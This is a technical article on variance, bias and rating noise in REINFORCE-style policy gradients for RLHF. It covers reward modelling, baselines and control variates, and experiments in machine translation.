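# Variance and noise sensitivity of REINFORCE-style policy gradients in preference-based fine-tuning

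## How preference judgements become training updates

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to produce responses people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns from those comparisons to give any response a numerical score. The language model then generates responses, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. REINFORCE-style policy gradients are the simplest family of algorithms for this last stage. They compute each update from a small sample of the model's own responses, so the update varies from sample to sample. Mistakes in the human judgements or the learned score also distort it.

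The scheme took its present form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to score, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict the person's choices and used its scores as the reward. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to InstructGPT, a general-purpose assistant, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their contractors ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning stage then used about 31,000 prompts without human labels, so any information about people's preferences in that stage came from the reward model's scores.

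### From a comparison to a reward

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. Response A suggests an apology, a short explanation and a new date. Response B suggests telling the professor that the student was busy and that professors have to put up with it. A rater picks A, and the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response together make one preference label. The label is only relative. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is often not correct, just better than the alternative shown.

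Raters can also give finer judgements, such as on a five-point or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce these to a winner and a loser before training. Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

To get from labels to a score, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

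P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is short for r(x, A), the reward of response A to prompt x. If two responses have equal rewards, raters should pick each 50% of the time. If A leads by 1 point, they should pick it 73% of the time, and if it leads by 3, 95% of the time. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction.

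Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula from a model of how the rater chooses. Suppose the rater perceives each response's reward plus a random disturbance, and picks the response with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a long right tail), the formula follows exactly. The model therefore allows for inconsistency, since our rater will sometimes pick the rude reply, though less often as the gap between the rewards widens. It does not account for a disturbance that favours the same kind of response every time.

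Developers usually build the reward model from a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r. Training minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the labels. If the reward model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for a label favouring B. The gradient is also larger in the second case, so once the model has the order right, a label with the winner and loser swapped produces a larger update than a correct one.

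### From a reward to an update

Once the reward model is in place, the rater is no longer needed. The policy, which is the language model in training, receives the student's question again and samples two new responses. Suppose the reward model scores them 1.8 and 0.2. REINFORCE multiplies each reward by the direction in parameter space that makes the corresponding response more likely, so the first response has nine times the weight of the second. The optimiser takes a small step along the combined direction, and training repeats this process with other prompts, often for thousands of batches.

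Unchecked, this loop can carry the policy into text quite unlike anything the raters compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref, and maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses, and it is zero when the two models agree. In practice the penalty often comes straight off each response's reward. With β = 0.1, a response that has become ten times likelier than it was at the start loses 0.23 points.

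Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the KL penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) also gives the first reason. Opinions differ on how much penalty a run needs. The training run in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used a coefficient of 0.001 with a divergence usually below 100, so the penalty was usually under a tenth of a point, and its developers suspected it was unnecessary. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations still had a KL penalty as of 2026, though many adaptations for reasoning tasks switch it off.

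The coefficient matters because of the policy the objective is aiming at. For a given reward, the best policy has the closed form

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y) / β)

If the starting model produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by one point, the best policy favours the higher-reward response by about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and an algorithm could treat each token as a separate action. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that RLHF does not need this. The reward model scores only finished responses, so no token before the last has its own reward apart from the KL term. Each new state is also just the old text plus one token, with no input from the outside world. The whole response can therefore count as one action with one reward.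 Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where one pull of the lever brings one payout. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same reward multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability. The simplification fits less well when a model acts in several real steps, such as running code and reading the result before it continues.

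Ahmadian and colleagues use "REINFORCE-style" for both the original 1992 REINFORCE algorithm and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is closely related. It also compares responses to the same prompt, but it divides by the spread of their rewards and limits the size of each update using a method from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, is more elaborate because it trains an additional network, the value function, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come.

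All of these methods sample new responses during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does not. They solved the closed form above for the reward, which gives r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, since only the gap between two rewards counts there. What remains is a loss that the policy can minimise directly on the preference labels, with no separate reward model:

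−log sigmoid(β log(π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)) − β log(π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)))

A mistaken label thus enters DPO's loss as it stands, whereas in a REINFORCE-style method it has to pass through the reward model first.

### Variance and bias

The objective is an average over every response the policy could give, and there are too many responses to compute it exactly. Meta's Llama 3, for example, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^500 different responses of a hundred tokens each. Training therefore has to use an estimate, which can go wrong in two ways.

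If the true gradient for one policy parameter is 2, a method that returns 0 half the time and 4 the other half has zero bias (the distance between its average and the truth) but a variance (the mean squared distance from its own average) of 4. A second method that always returns 3 has a bias of 1 and zero variance. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so on a single draw the second method has the lower error, 1 against 4. Averaging n independent draws reduces the first method's error to 4/n, which equals the second method's error at four draws and falls to 0.04 at a hundred. The second method's error stays at 1 because its average is still 3.

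A policy gradient estimate has variance even when every reward is correct, because it depends on which responses are sampled. Lambert names the small, random sample as the main cause, and adds that the variance is larger when rewards are sparse, with most responses scoring 0 or 1. Any errors in the feedback are additional to this variance.

### Where feedback errors come from

Some errors are slips, where the rater misreads or clicks the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so the flip rate ρ, the probability that a label is reversed, is 5% even for an obvious choice. Under Bradley-Terry alone, the chance of a wrong choice would be 0.7% when the gap is 5 points, and lower for larger gaps. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations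 in Atari* (2018), reported observed mistake rates of between 5% and 10% in its human-labelled experiments.

Raters also disagree when none of them has made a mistake. In the InstructGPT project, two labellers agreed about 73% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some of this disagreement does not come from different preferences. One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may be consistent. Other annotators have no opinion but answer because they are required to. In two datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions rather than being pure noise. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators,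 the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Using fewer annotators changes some verdicts by chance, so these figures probably overstate the bias somewhat.

Most raters also share some biases. Lambert lists a liking for long answers, certain formatting and flattery, along with a tendency to judge a response by its opening words. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that the stress of annotation work might also shift what a whole workforce rewards. They propose a plan for auditing this but have not measured the effect. Whether or not stress has this effect, they are right that more labels average out moods that vary independently around a stable preference, but not a lasting shift that raters share. Checks on agreement between raters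 also miss such a shift, because it moves their judgements in the same direction.

Even with flawless raters, the reward model would make errors, because it is trained on a limited number of pairs and has to extrapolate to everything else, including responses from a policy that changes during training. When raters are imperfect, the reward model also memorises some of their errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes how this happens and argues that labelling errors cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts, whereas many correction methods assume a uniform error rate.

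### How an error reaches the policy

For the policy, the origin of an error matters less than whether the error repeats. Write the reward that a response receives in training as

received reward = r*(x,y) + b(x,y) + e(x,y) + ε

where r* is the reward that the intended raters' considered judgements would imply. The last term, ε, is fresh zero-mean noise with variance σ²: every act of scoring draws a new value. The term e is an error fixed in the reward model, an accident of which labels went into it and how the fit turned out. It stays the same for a given response as long as that reward model is in use, but a reward model fitted to a new batch of labels would have a different e. Systematic bias, b, is whatever would still be there on average after any number of such refits. Suppose that a response deserves a reward of 1.0:

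| Form of error | Scored twice in the same run | Scored after a refit on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh zero-mean noise | 1.4, then 0.7 | 0.9, then 1.2 |
| Error fixed in the reward model | 1.4, then 1.4 | 0.8, then 0.8 |
| Systematic bias | 1.4, then 1.4 | 1.4, then 1.4 |

Within one training run, the second and third rows look identical.

If a person scores the policy's responses live, a wrong click adds noise to that rating only, but a wrong click in the reward model's training data becomes part of e, and the model reproduces its effect whenever that response or a similar one comes up. An ordinary reward model always gives the same text the same score, so nearly all the error in standard RLHF is of this repeating kind. Wrong clicks also contribute to b. If 90% of raters favour A and one label in ten flips at random, the expected share for A falls to 82%, and the fitted gap shrinks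 from 2.2 points to 1.5 however many labels the developers collect.

Disagreement is harder to classify as noise or bias, because r* depends on whose judgement counts. When 60% of users want the long answer and 40% want the short one, a single reward ranks the long one higher. This is not an error if the target is the average user, but it is a systematic bias relative to what the 40% want, and more labels from the same population won't remove it.

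## From 1992: the REINFORCE gradient, its variance and the effect of noisy rewards

How much harm a reward error does depends on how the update uses the reward. REINFORCE-style methods still use the rule that *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) presented for small neural networks with random outputs. The name stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". In current terms, each update is a learning rate times the advantage times the score vector.

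### The estimator

Take a single prompt and write π(y) for π(y|x). The average reward is J = Σ π(y) r(y), where the sum runs over every possible response. Only π depends on the model's parameters, so

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y)

Nobody can compute this sum, since there are far too many responses. Sampling does not help yet either, because the terms do not carry the weights π(y) that would make the sum an average over the policy's own responses. Calculus supplies the missing weights. The derivative of log π is ∇π / π, so ∇π = π ∇log π, and therefore

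∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[r s]

where s is the score vector. This is an average over the policy's own responses, so K samples y₁, …, y_K give an estimate of it:

ĝ = (1/K) Σ r(yᵢ) s(yᵢ)

The formula does not involve the derivative of the reward. The algorithm needs only the reward values, which can come from a program, a second neural network or a person with a rating form.

Williams proved that the average update equals the learning rate times the true gradient. He took the average over the inputs, the network's outputs and the reward for any given input and output, so the theorem already covered rewards that vary for the same response to the same input. It requires the distribution of rewards to stay the same over time, which would exclude raters whose standards drift.

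Williams also described an "episodic" version, in which a network runs for several time steps and receives one reward at the end. The update multiplies that reward by the sum of the score vectors from all the steps. A language model that writes a response token by token and then receives a single reward is a case of this. In Williams's simulations, the episodic version learned especially slowly. This did not surprise him, because it spreads credit or blame evenly over everything that came before the reward.

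### Variance without any rating errors

Suppose the policy can send the student from the earlier example only two replies, with rewards of 10 and 9. A single logit θ sets the probability of the better reply, p = sigmoid(θ). The score is then 1 − p for the better reply and −p for the other.

At p = 0.5 the true gradient is 0.5 × (10 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (9 × −0.5) = 0.25, so θ should go up. But the estimate from a single sample is 5 if the policy produces the better reply and −4.5 if it produces the worse one. The variance of this estimate is 22.56, so its standard deviation is 4.75, or 19 times the gradient. Half of all single-sample updates make the worse reply more likely, because its reward of 9 is positive.

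If the rewards are 110 and 109, the true gradient is still 0.25, but the variance rises to about 3,000. In RLHF, the Bradley-Terry model fixes only the gaps between rewards, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. Without some correction, the variance of the update would depend on that zero point.

Williams also pointed out that if the reward is always positive and there is no baseline, the parameter of a two-output network of this kind follows a random walk that drifts towards the better output but has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one.

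### Why a baseline leaves the mean unchanged

The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward, so that each sample contributes (r − b) s. This changes the average by −E[b s], which is zero:

E[b s] = b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇ Σ π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. With a baseline of 9.5, the advantage and score in the example are both 0.5 for the better reply and both −0.5 for the worse one. Both replies give an estimate of exactly 0.25, so the variance falls from 22.56 to 0.

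The proof moves b outside the sum over responses, which is valid only if b does not depend on which response the policy sampled. It can depend on the prompt, on past rewards or on the rewards of other responses, as the leave-one-out baseline does. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) notes that b can even be random, as long as it is independent of the action given the state.

*Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* (Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, 2004) showed that a baseline is an example of a control variate, a general statistical method. To estimate the average of a quantity f, one can subtract another quantity φ whose average is known, then add that average back. The variance becomes Var(f) − 2 Cov(f, φ) + Var(φ), which is lower than Var(f) if φ follows f closely enough. Here f is r s and φ is b s, whose average is known to be zero.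 When all the rewards are close to 9.5, setting b = 9.5 makes b s follow r s very closely.

### The baseline with the lowest variance

Because s is a vector, "variance" from here on means the sum of the variances of its components, and |s|² means the sum of their squares. The variance of one sample is

E[(r − b)² |s|²] − |∇J|²

Only the first term depends on b. Its derivative with respect to b is −2 E[(r − b) |s|²], and setting this to zero gives

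b* = E[|s|² r] / E[|s|²]

The best constant baseline, b*, is the average reward with each response weighted by the squared length of its score vector s. Weaver and Tao (2001) derived the condition behind this formula in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Greensmith and colleagues showed that using any other constant b adds (b − b*)² E[|s|²] to the lowest variance that a constant can achieve.

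The mean reward is the usual choice, and people often call it optimal. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, for example, write that the baseline with the lowest variance is the expected reward for the prompt. In general it isn't. The gap between the two is

b* − E[r] = Cov(|s|², r) / E[|s|²]

so the mean is a good approximation when the reward has little to do with the length of the score vector. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, puts the matter correctly: the mean reward minimises an upper bound on the variance. One such bound replaces |s|² with its largest possible value. What remains is a constant times E[(r − b)²], and the mean does minimise that. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) also contains a short proof that the mean is not the best constant.

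Weaver and Tao may have contributed to the confusion, since their main theorem is that the average reward *is* the optimal baseline. But that theorem applies to a process that runs forever, in the limit where distant rewards count as much as immediate ones. In their three-state test system, the best baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward with a discount factor of 0.4, and very close to the average with a factor of 0.99. A response that receives one reward and then ends is at the opposite extreme, and in that case their condition gives b*.

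For two possible outputs, Peter Dayan found in 1990 that the baseline that minimizes variance is the mean reward with the probabilities swapped. In the example, this is b* = (1 − p) × 10 + p × 9. At p = 0.5, b* equals the mean reward. At p = 0.99, the mean reward is 9.99 but b* is 9.01, close to the rare reply's reward of 9. The rare reply has a score of −0.99 and the common one a score of 0.01, so nearly all the variance comes from the few times the policy gives the rare reply. A baseline close to that reply's reward keeps those updates small.

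How much this matters for language models depends on what correlates with |s|², and response length may be one such factor. The score vector of a response is the sum of its tokens' score vectors, each of which has a mean of zero given the preceding text. The cross terms therefore average to zero, and E[|s|²] is the sum of the tokens' individual contributions. If these are of similar size, a response three times as long has about three times the |s|² on average. If a 100-token response with reward 1 and a 300-token response with reward 2 are equally likely, the mean reward is 1.5, but the length-weighted average, which would be close to b*, is 1.75. Xu and Ding mention a method called OPO that uses a length-weighted baseline.

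Still, most developers reasonably settle for an ordinary mean. Computing the exact b* requires the length of every response's score vector, while ordinary training code computes only the combined gradient of a batch. Williams, who knew of Dayan's result, wrote that the optimal baseline was harder to estimate and that the improvement in Dayan's simulations was slight.

### What noisy ratings add

So far every reward has been exact. Now let a rater, or any other source of scores, return r + ε, where ε is fresh noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent of the response and of every other rating. One sample becomes

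(r + ε − b) s = (r − b) s + ε s

The average of the new term is E[ε] E[s] = 0, so the mean of the estimate is still the true gradient. For the variance, expand the square. The cross term contains a single factor of ε and averages to zero, which leaves E[ε² |s|²] = σ² E[|s|²]. With K samples,

Var(with noise) = Var(without noise) + σ² E[|s|²] / K

The baseline b does not appear in the added term, so a better baseline can reduce the first term on the right to its minimum (zero in the two-reply example) but cannot change the second. Greensmith and colleagues proved a more general version, in which a noisy estimate of future reward replaces its true expected value and the extra variance again does not depend on the baseline.

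The added term has the same form as the variance added by a poor baseline, (b − b*)² E[|s|²]. Rating noise with a standard deviation of 1 therefore adds exactly as much variance as a baseline that is off by 1 point. Better estimation can correct the baseline but not the rating noise. An estimated baseline can also add noise, which is Xu and Ding's complaint about baselines that average only a small group of responses.

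The one exception is noise that several ratings share. If a rater in a generous mood adds 1 point to every score in a session, subtracting the reward of another response from that session removes the extra point. Kim and colleagues apply this principle to agents in unpredictable environments. From what actually happened, they predict the return a different action would have produced with the same luck, and use that prediction as the baseline. The luck affects both returns, so it cancels. The proof above allows this because the luck, though random, does not depend on the action. A misread or a wrong click affects only one rating, so no other rating contains the same error to subtract.

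In the two-reply example E[|s|²] is p(1 − p). At p = 0.5, noise with σ = 1 adds a variance of 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.5, to an estimate whose true value is 0.25. If the noise is normally distributed, about 31% of single-sample updates now have the wrong sign, even with the perfect baseline. In general, for two replies whose rewards differ by Δ,

noise / signal = (σ / Δ) / √(p(1 − p))

The first factor compares the noise with the gap between the rewards, and it is a property of the ratings alone. The second is what REINFORCE does to it. It is never less than 2, and it grows as the policy becomes more confident. The table gives the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate as a multiple of the true gradient:

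| Baseline and ratings | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline, exact ratings | 19 | 30 | 91 |
| Mean reward, exact ratings | 0 | 2.7 | 9.8 |
| Best constant, exact ratings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best constant, rating noise with σ = 1 | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |

The last row is the same if p is the probability of the worse reply. Suppose the policy gives the rude reply 99% of the time. The noise in one sample is then ten times the signal, and it takes an average over about 100 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the signal, compared with 4 samples at p = 0.5. Only about one of those 100 replies will be polite, so the correction depends largely on one noisy rating.

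The correction is still possible. With a small learning rate, 100 single-sample updates have about the same effect as one update from a batch of 100, because the signal accumulates in proportion to the number of updates and the noise only in proportion to its square root. The noise makes the correction slower, so it requires more ratings. The same σ also adds roughly twice the variance when responses are twice as long, because E[|s|²] is a sum over tokens.

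### Many cheap ratings or a few accurate ones

If noise adds variance and more samples reduce it, someone with a fixed budget has to choose between less noisy ratings and more ratings. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) analysed this choice in *On Training in Imagination*. They study agents that train inside a learned simulation of the world and receive their rewards from a learned reward model, but they analyse reward noise in REINFORCE separately, and their result does not depend on the simulation.

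In their Theorem 2, an agent acts for H steps and receives a noisy reward at each one, and a reward j steps ahead counts γ^j as much as an immediate one. The noise is independent across steps, with mean zero and variance σ². Then zero-mean noise leaves the estimate unbiased, and the variance rises by at most

σ² H W² / (K (1 − γ)²)

where W² is the average, over runs, of the largest squared score vector among the steps. With a single step and γ = 0, this is σ² E[|s|²] / K, the exact value from above. With many steps it is only an upper bound, and it can be a very loose one. If the noise is independent of everything the agent does, a direct calculation replaces 1/(1 − γ)² with at most 1/(1 − γ²), and at γ = 0.99 that makes the bound at least 199 times too high.

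The theorem also contains a small error. The discounted objective requires a factor of γ^t on the contribution of step t, which Kim and colleagues include in their estimator and Timor and colleagues leave out. Without it, the estimate is biased with or without noise. The omission does not affect the conclusion about noise or the one-step case.

For the budget question, let c be the cost of rating one run and σ²(c) the noise variance of a rating at that cost. A budget of B then pays for K = B/c runs, and the bound becomes proportional to c σ²(c). Timor and colleagues minimise this product for three possible relationships between cost and noise.

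In the first, the noise variance falls as a power of the price, σ²(c) = A / c^p, where p is now an exponent, not a probability. If p is above 1, doubling the price more than halves the variance, so the best policy is to buy the most accurate ratings on offer. If p is below 1, the best policy is to buy the cheapest ratings. At p = 1, the price makes no difference.

In the second, the variance falls linearly with price and reaches zero at some price c_max. The product is then zero at c_max and approaches zero as the price does, so either extreme is good and paying half of c_max is the worst choice.

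The third has a floor, σ²(c) = σ²_floor + A/c, so some noise remains in each rating at any price. The cheapest ratings are always the best choice here, because only a larger number of runs can average out the floor.

The most familiar way to improve a rating is to average the ratings of several people. Using n independent raters multiplies the cost by n and divides the variance by n, which is the case p = 1. In the two-reply example at p = 0.5, with σ = 1 and a budget of 100 ratings, rating 100 responses once each gives a noise variance of 0.25 / 100 = 0.0025. Rating 25 responses four times each gives 0.0625 / 25, which is also 0.0025.

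But the product c σ²(c) covers only the variance from noise. Sampling responses also adds variance, which falls as the number of responses grows, however accurate the ratings are. Without a baseline, this sampling variance would be 0.23 for the 100 responses and 0.90 for the 25. Including it breaks the tie at p = 1 in favor of single ratings of more responses, and reduces the advantage of the most accurate ratings in the other cases.

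The analysis also leaves out the cost of generating responses, which instead favors having more people rate each response. If one response costs as much to generate as g ratings, the best number of raters per response is √(g × noise variance / sampling variance), where both variances are for a single response with a single rating. If the two variances are equal and a response costs as much as four ratings, the best number is two.

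### Errors that more samples do not remove

All of this assumes that the noise averages out. Proposition 2 of Timor and colleagues covers a reward with a systematic bias b(x,y) that depends on the response. (This b is the bias from the first section, not the baseline.) For a single response, the average of the estimate becomes

E[(r + b) s] = ∇J + E[b s]

and the mean squared error is the variance divided by K, plus |E[b s]|². Only the first part shrinks as K grows.

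Suppose raters like long answers, and the worse of the two replies gains 1.5 points for its length. The rewards are now 10 and 10.5, so at p = 0.5 the average update is 0.25 × (10 − 10.5) = −0.125 instead of 0.25. With a good baseline and rating noise of σ = 1, the mean squared error is 0.25/K + 0.14. A larger batch makes the policy move towards the worse reply more reliably. At K = 16, the noise gives the estimate the right sign about 16% of the time, but at K = 1,600 this essentially never happens.

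A rating bias changes the average update only if it favours some responses to a prompt over others. If raters add 1.5 points to every response, E[b s] = 1.5 × E[s] = 0, and the bias acts like a badly chosen baseline.

Errors fixed in the reward model are harder to place. The proposition applies to them, because within one training run they act just like a bias. However, a policy that can produce an enormous number of responses rarely samples the same one twice. If the reward model's errors were unrelated from one response to the next, each new sample would come with a new error, and the errors would partly cancel like fresh noise. For N equally likely responses with independent errors of variance σ_e², the expected squared error that remains after unlimited sampling is

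σ_e² E[|s|²] / N

which is what fresh noise would leave after N samples. With 1,000 such responses, the first few hundred samples reduce the error almost as fast as if it were fresh noise, and after several thousand there is little left to gain.

This is less reassuring than it looks, for two reasons. Reward models give similar scores to similar texts, so their errors are correlated, and the number of independent errors is much smaller than the number of responses. As training goes on, the policy also concentrates on fewer responses, which lowers N. These are the responses that the reward model scores highly, including the ones it overrates.

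The lecture note *Machine Learning* recommends lowering the extra variance by training a predictor of the reward on noisy samples. A reward model in RLHF has much the same effect. Its remaining errors are the same each time it scores a given response, so the term σ² E[|s|²] / K is close to zero in standard RLHF. The term matters when people rate the policy's responses live, or when a language model acts as judge and its scores for the same response vary.

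### How noise and signal change during training

The two-reply example suggests that the estimate gets relatively noisier as the policy becomes more confident. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, studied this in control problems, with exact rewards and no baseline. They define the noise-to-signal ratio as the variance of the estimate divided by the squared length of the true gradient. (The ratios in the table above are square roots of this, so a 10 there is a 100 here.) They computed the ratio exactly for simple systems and found that it does not stay below a fixed limit, although theories of optimisation often assume that it does.

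Each action their policies choose is a number, such as how hard to push an object. The policy draws it from a bell curve whose mean depends on the current state, and training adjusts both the mean and the width of the curve. For a linear system with one step, they showed that when the curve is narrow, the ratio grows in proportion to the variance of the starting state divided by the variance of the actions. If actions are penalized, the best policy has no randomness, so the ratio grows without limit as training approaches that policy. The variance can also grow exponentially with the number of steps if the policy leaves the system unstable.

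They then tracked three optimisers on the same problem, in which the policy has to push an object to a target position over 30 steps. Gradient descent with the exact gradient converged smoothly. Stochastic gradient descent and Adam (a widely used optimiser that adapts its step sizes) used sampled gradients. Both were stable early on but began to oscillate near the optimum, where the ratio was high.

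In a system with quadratic dynamics, small batches and a large learning rate made the policy collapse. The policy was already close to the optimum when one inaccurate step narrowed the bell curve. The ratio then rose sharply, and the next estimates were even less accurate. With a larger batch the collapse came later, and with the exact gradient it did not happen, which is good evidence that sampling error caused it. Han and Yang also saw the ratio and the performance fluctuate together in two simulated walking robots, but this is only a correlation. They regard the general relationship between the ratio and instability as an open problem.

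In these systems, an exact baseline stops the estimate from blowing up as the curve narrows, but the blow-up can persist if the baseline has an error that does not shrink with the curve. Rating noise adds variance in the same way as a baseline error of the same size, so noisy ratings should bring the blow-up back even with an exact baseline, though Han and Yang did not test this.

Their results do not transfer unchanged to language models. When a policy samples from a bell curve, the score vector gets longer as the curve narrows, so the variance grows sharply and a single update can change the policy drastically. A language model chooses from a list of tokens, and the score for any one logit always lies between −1 and 1. In the two-reply example, the variance falls as p approaches 1, but the squared gradient falls faster, so the ratio of variance to squared gradient still rises. The likely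 result is slow, erratic progress rather than one disastrous step, though an optimiser such as Adam can scale the small, noisy gradients back up to steps of normal size.

Han and Yang also considered adding an entropy bonus. The best policy is then a Gaussian with positive width, so the ratio stays finite at the optimum, but a run of noisy updates can still push the width far below its optimal value. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar effect. Suppose two replies start out equally likely and training has reached the best policy under the penalty. If the rating noise is as large as the gap between the rewards, the noise it adds to the gradient estimate has a standard deviation 2.3 times the reward's part of the gradient at β = 1 and 148 times at β = 0.1.

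## 2017 and 2018: learning from noisy ratings in machine translation

In language tasks, researchers first tried these gradients with imperfect human feedback on machine translation. Writing a reference translation takes a professional, but many more people can rate a machine translation, and some websites already asked their users to. Facebook, for example, showed a five-star rating scale under its translations. Translation is also a hard case for learning from samples, because a user rates only one of a sentence's many possible translations. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) puts their number at about 10^94 for a 20-word sentence.

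Machine translation appealed to experimenters mainly because large collections of human reference translations already existed. A program can score a machine's output by its overlap with the reference, usually with BLEU, which measures shared word sequences and gives a score from 0 to 100. If the model sees only the score and not the reference, the program can stand in for a human rater. The experimenter then knows the correct reward and can add errors of a chosen kind and size.

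### Control variates with exact rewards

Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, used rewards without rating errors and examined how much variance reduction could help. They trained a French-to-English model on European Parliament debates, then adapted it to news commentary and TED talks. For each sentence, they sampled one translation from the model, gave it one score based on its overlap with the reference, and made a REINFORCE update. This raised BLEU by 2.3 to 2.9 points on news and by 4.2 to 5.2 points on TED talks.

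They then tried two control variates. One was a baseline equal to the average of all past rewards. With this baseline, the model lowers the probability of sampled translations that score below the average, instead of making every sampled translation more likely. This added about another point, for a total gain of up to 4.1 on news and 5.9 on TED talks.

The other control variate was the score vector itself, with a separate coefficient for each parameter. If X is the gradient estimate for one parameter and Y is a control variate with mean zero, the variance of X − cY is lowest at

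c = Cov(X, Y) / Var(Y)

With Y equal to the parameter's component of the score vector, this c is the best constant baseline for that parameter alone. In theory it should do at least as well as the average reward. In the experiments it changed little, and in one case the gain was 0.65 points smaller than with no control variate. This may be because a separate coefficient for every parameter is hard to estimate from few samples. It may also be because of an error in the paper's formula for c, which has Var(X) in the denominator instead of Var(Y). If the code has the same error, the result is weak evidence about the method.

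### Three kinds of imperfect rater

Nguyen and colleagues added errors to the ratings. They used TED talks translated from German and Chinese into English. They first trained a model on about 190,000 reference translations for each language pair, then trained it further on about 165,000 sentences using only ratings. The model went through these sentences once, sampling one translation and receiving one rating for each.

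With one sample per sentence, there are no other responses to compare it with, so the baseline came from a second network. This network read the source sentence and the translation so far, and predicted the final rating. The update was

Σ (R − V(words before t)) ∇log π(word t | words before t)

where the sum runs over the positions t, R is the rating and V is the second network's prediction. V depends only on the words before position t, so it is a valid baseline, like PPO's value function. Nguyen and colleagues had also tried a network that predicts the value of every possible next word, but could not get reasonable results from it. They explain that such a network tends to overestimate words the model rarely picks.

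With exact ratings, the average score of the sampled translations rose 2.8 points from a starting 38.3 for German source text, and 1.1 points from 32.8 for Chinese. Nguyen and colleagues then produced inexact ratings by distorting the true score, s, in three ways.

People usually rate on a coarse scale, so one distortion rounded s to one of g + 1 evenly spaced levels. With six or more levels, the gain was as large as with exact scores. It shrank with fewer levels, but even ratings of only 0 or 1 improved the model by at least a point.

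To imitate disagreement between raters, they used 7,200 translations that several workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had each rated from 0 to 100. They took the average rating of a translation as the truth and measured how far individual ratings strayed from it. The standard deviation was small at both ends of the scale and largest in the middle, roughly

σ(s) = 0.64 s for s below 50, and 0.67 (100 − s) above

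so a translation that deserves 50 could easily get anything from 20 to 80. The simulated rater returned s plus normally distributed noise with variance λσ(s)², where λ = 1 matches the human data.

Noise at about 20% of the human variance caused no loss. At 100%, the gain fell by about 30% in both language pairs. Beyond that, the gain shrank quickly, though the model still ended up better than it started.

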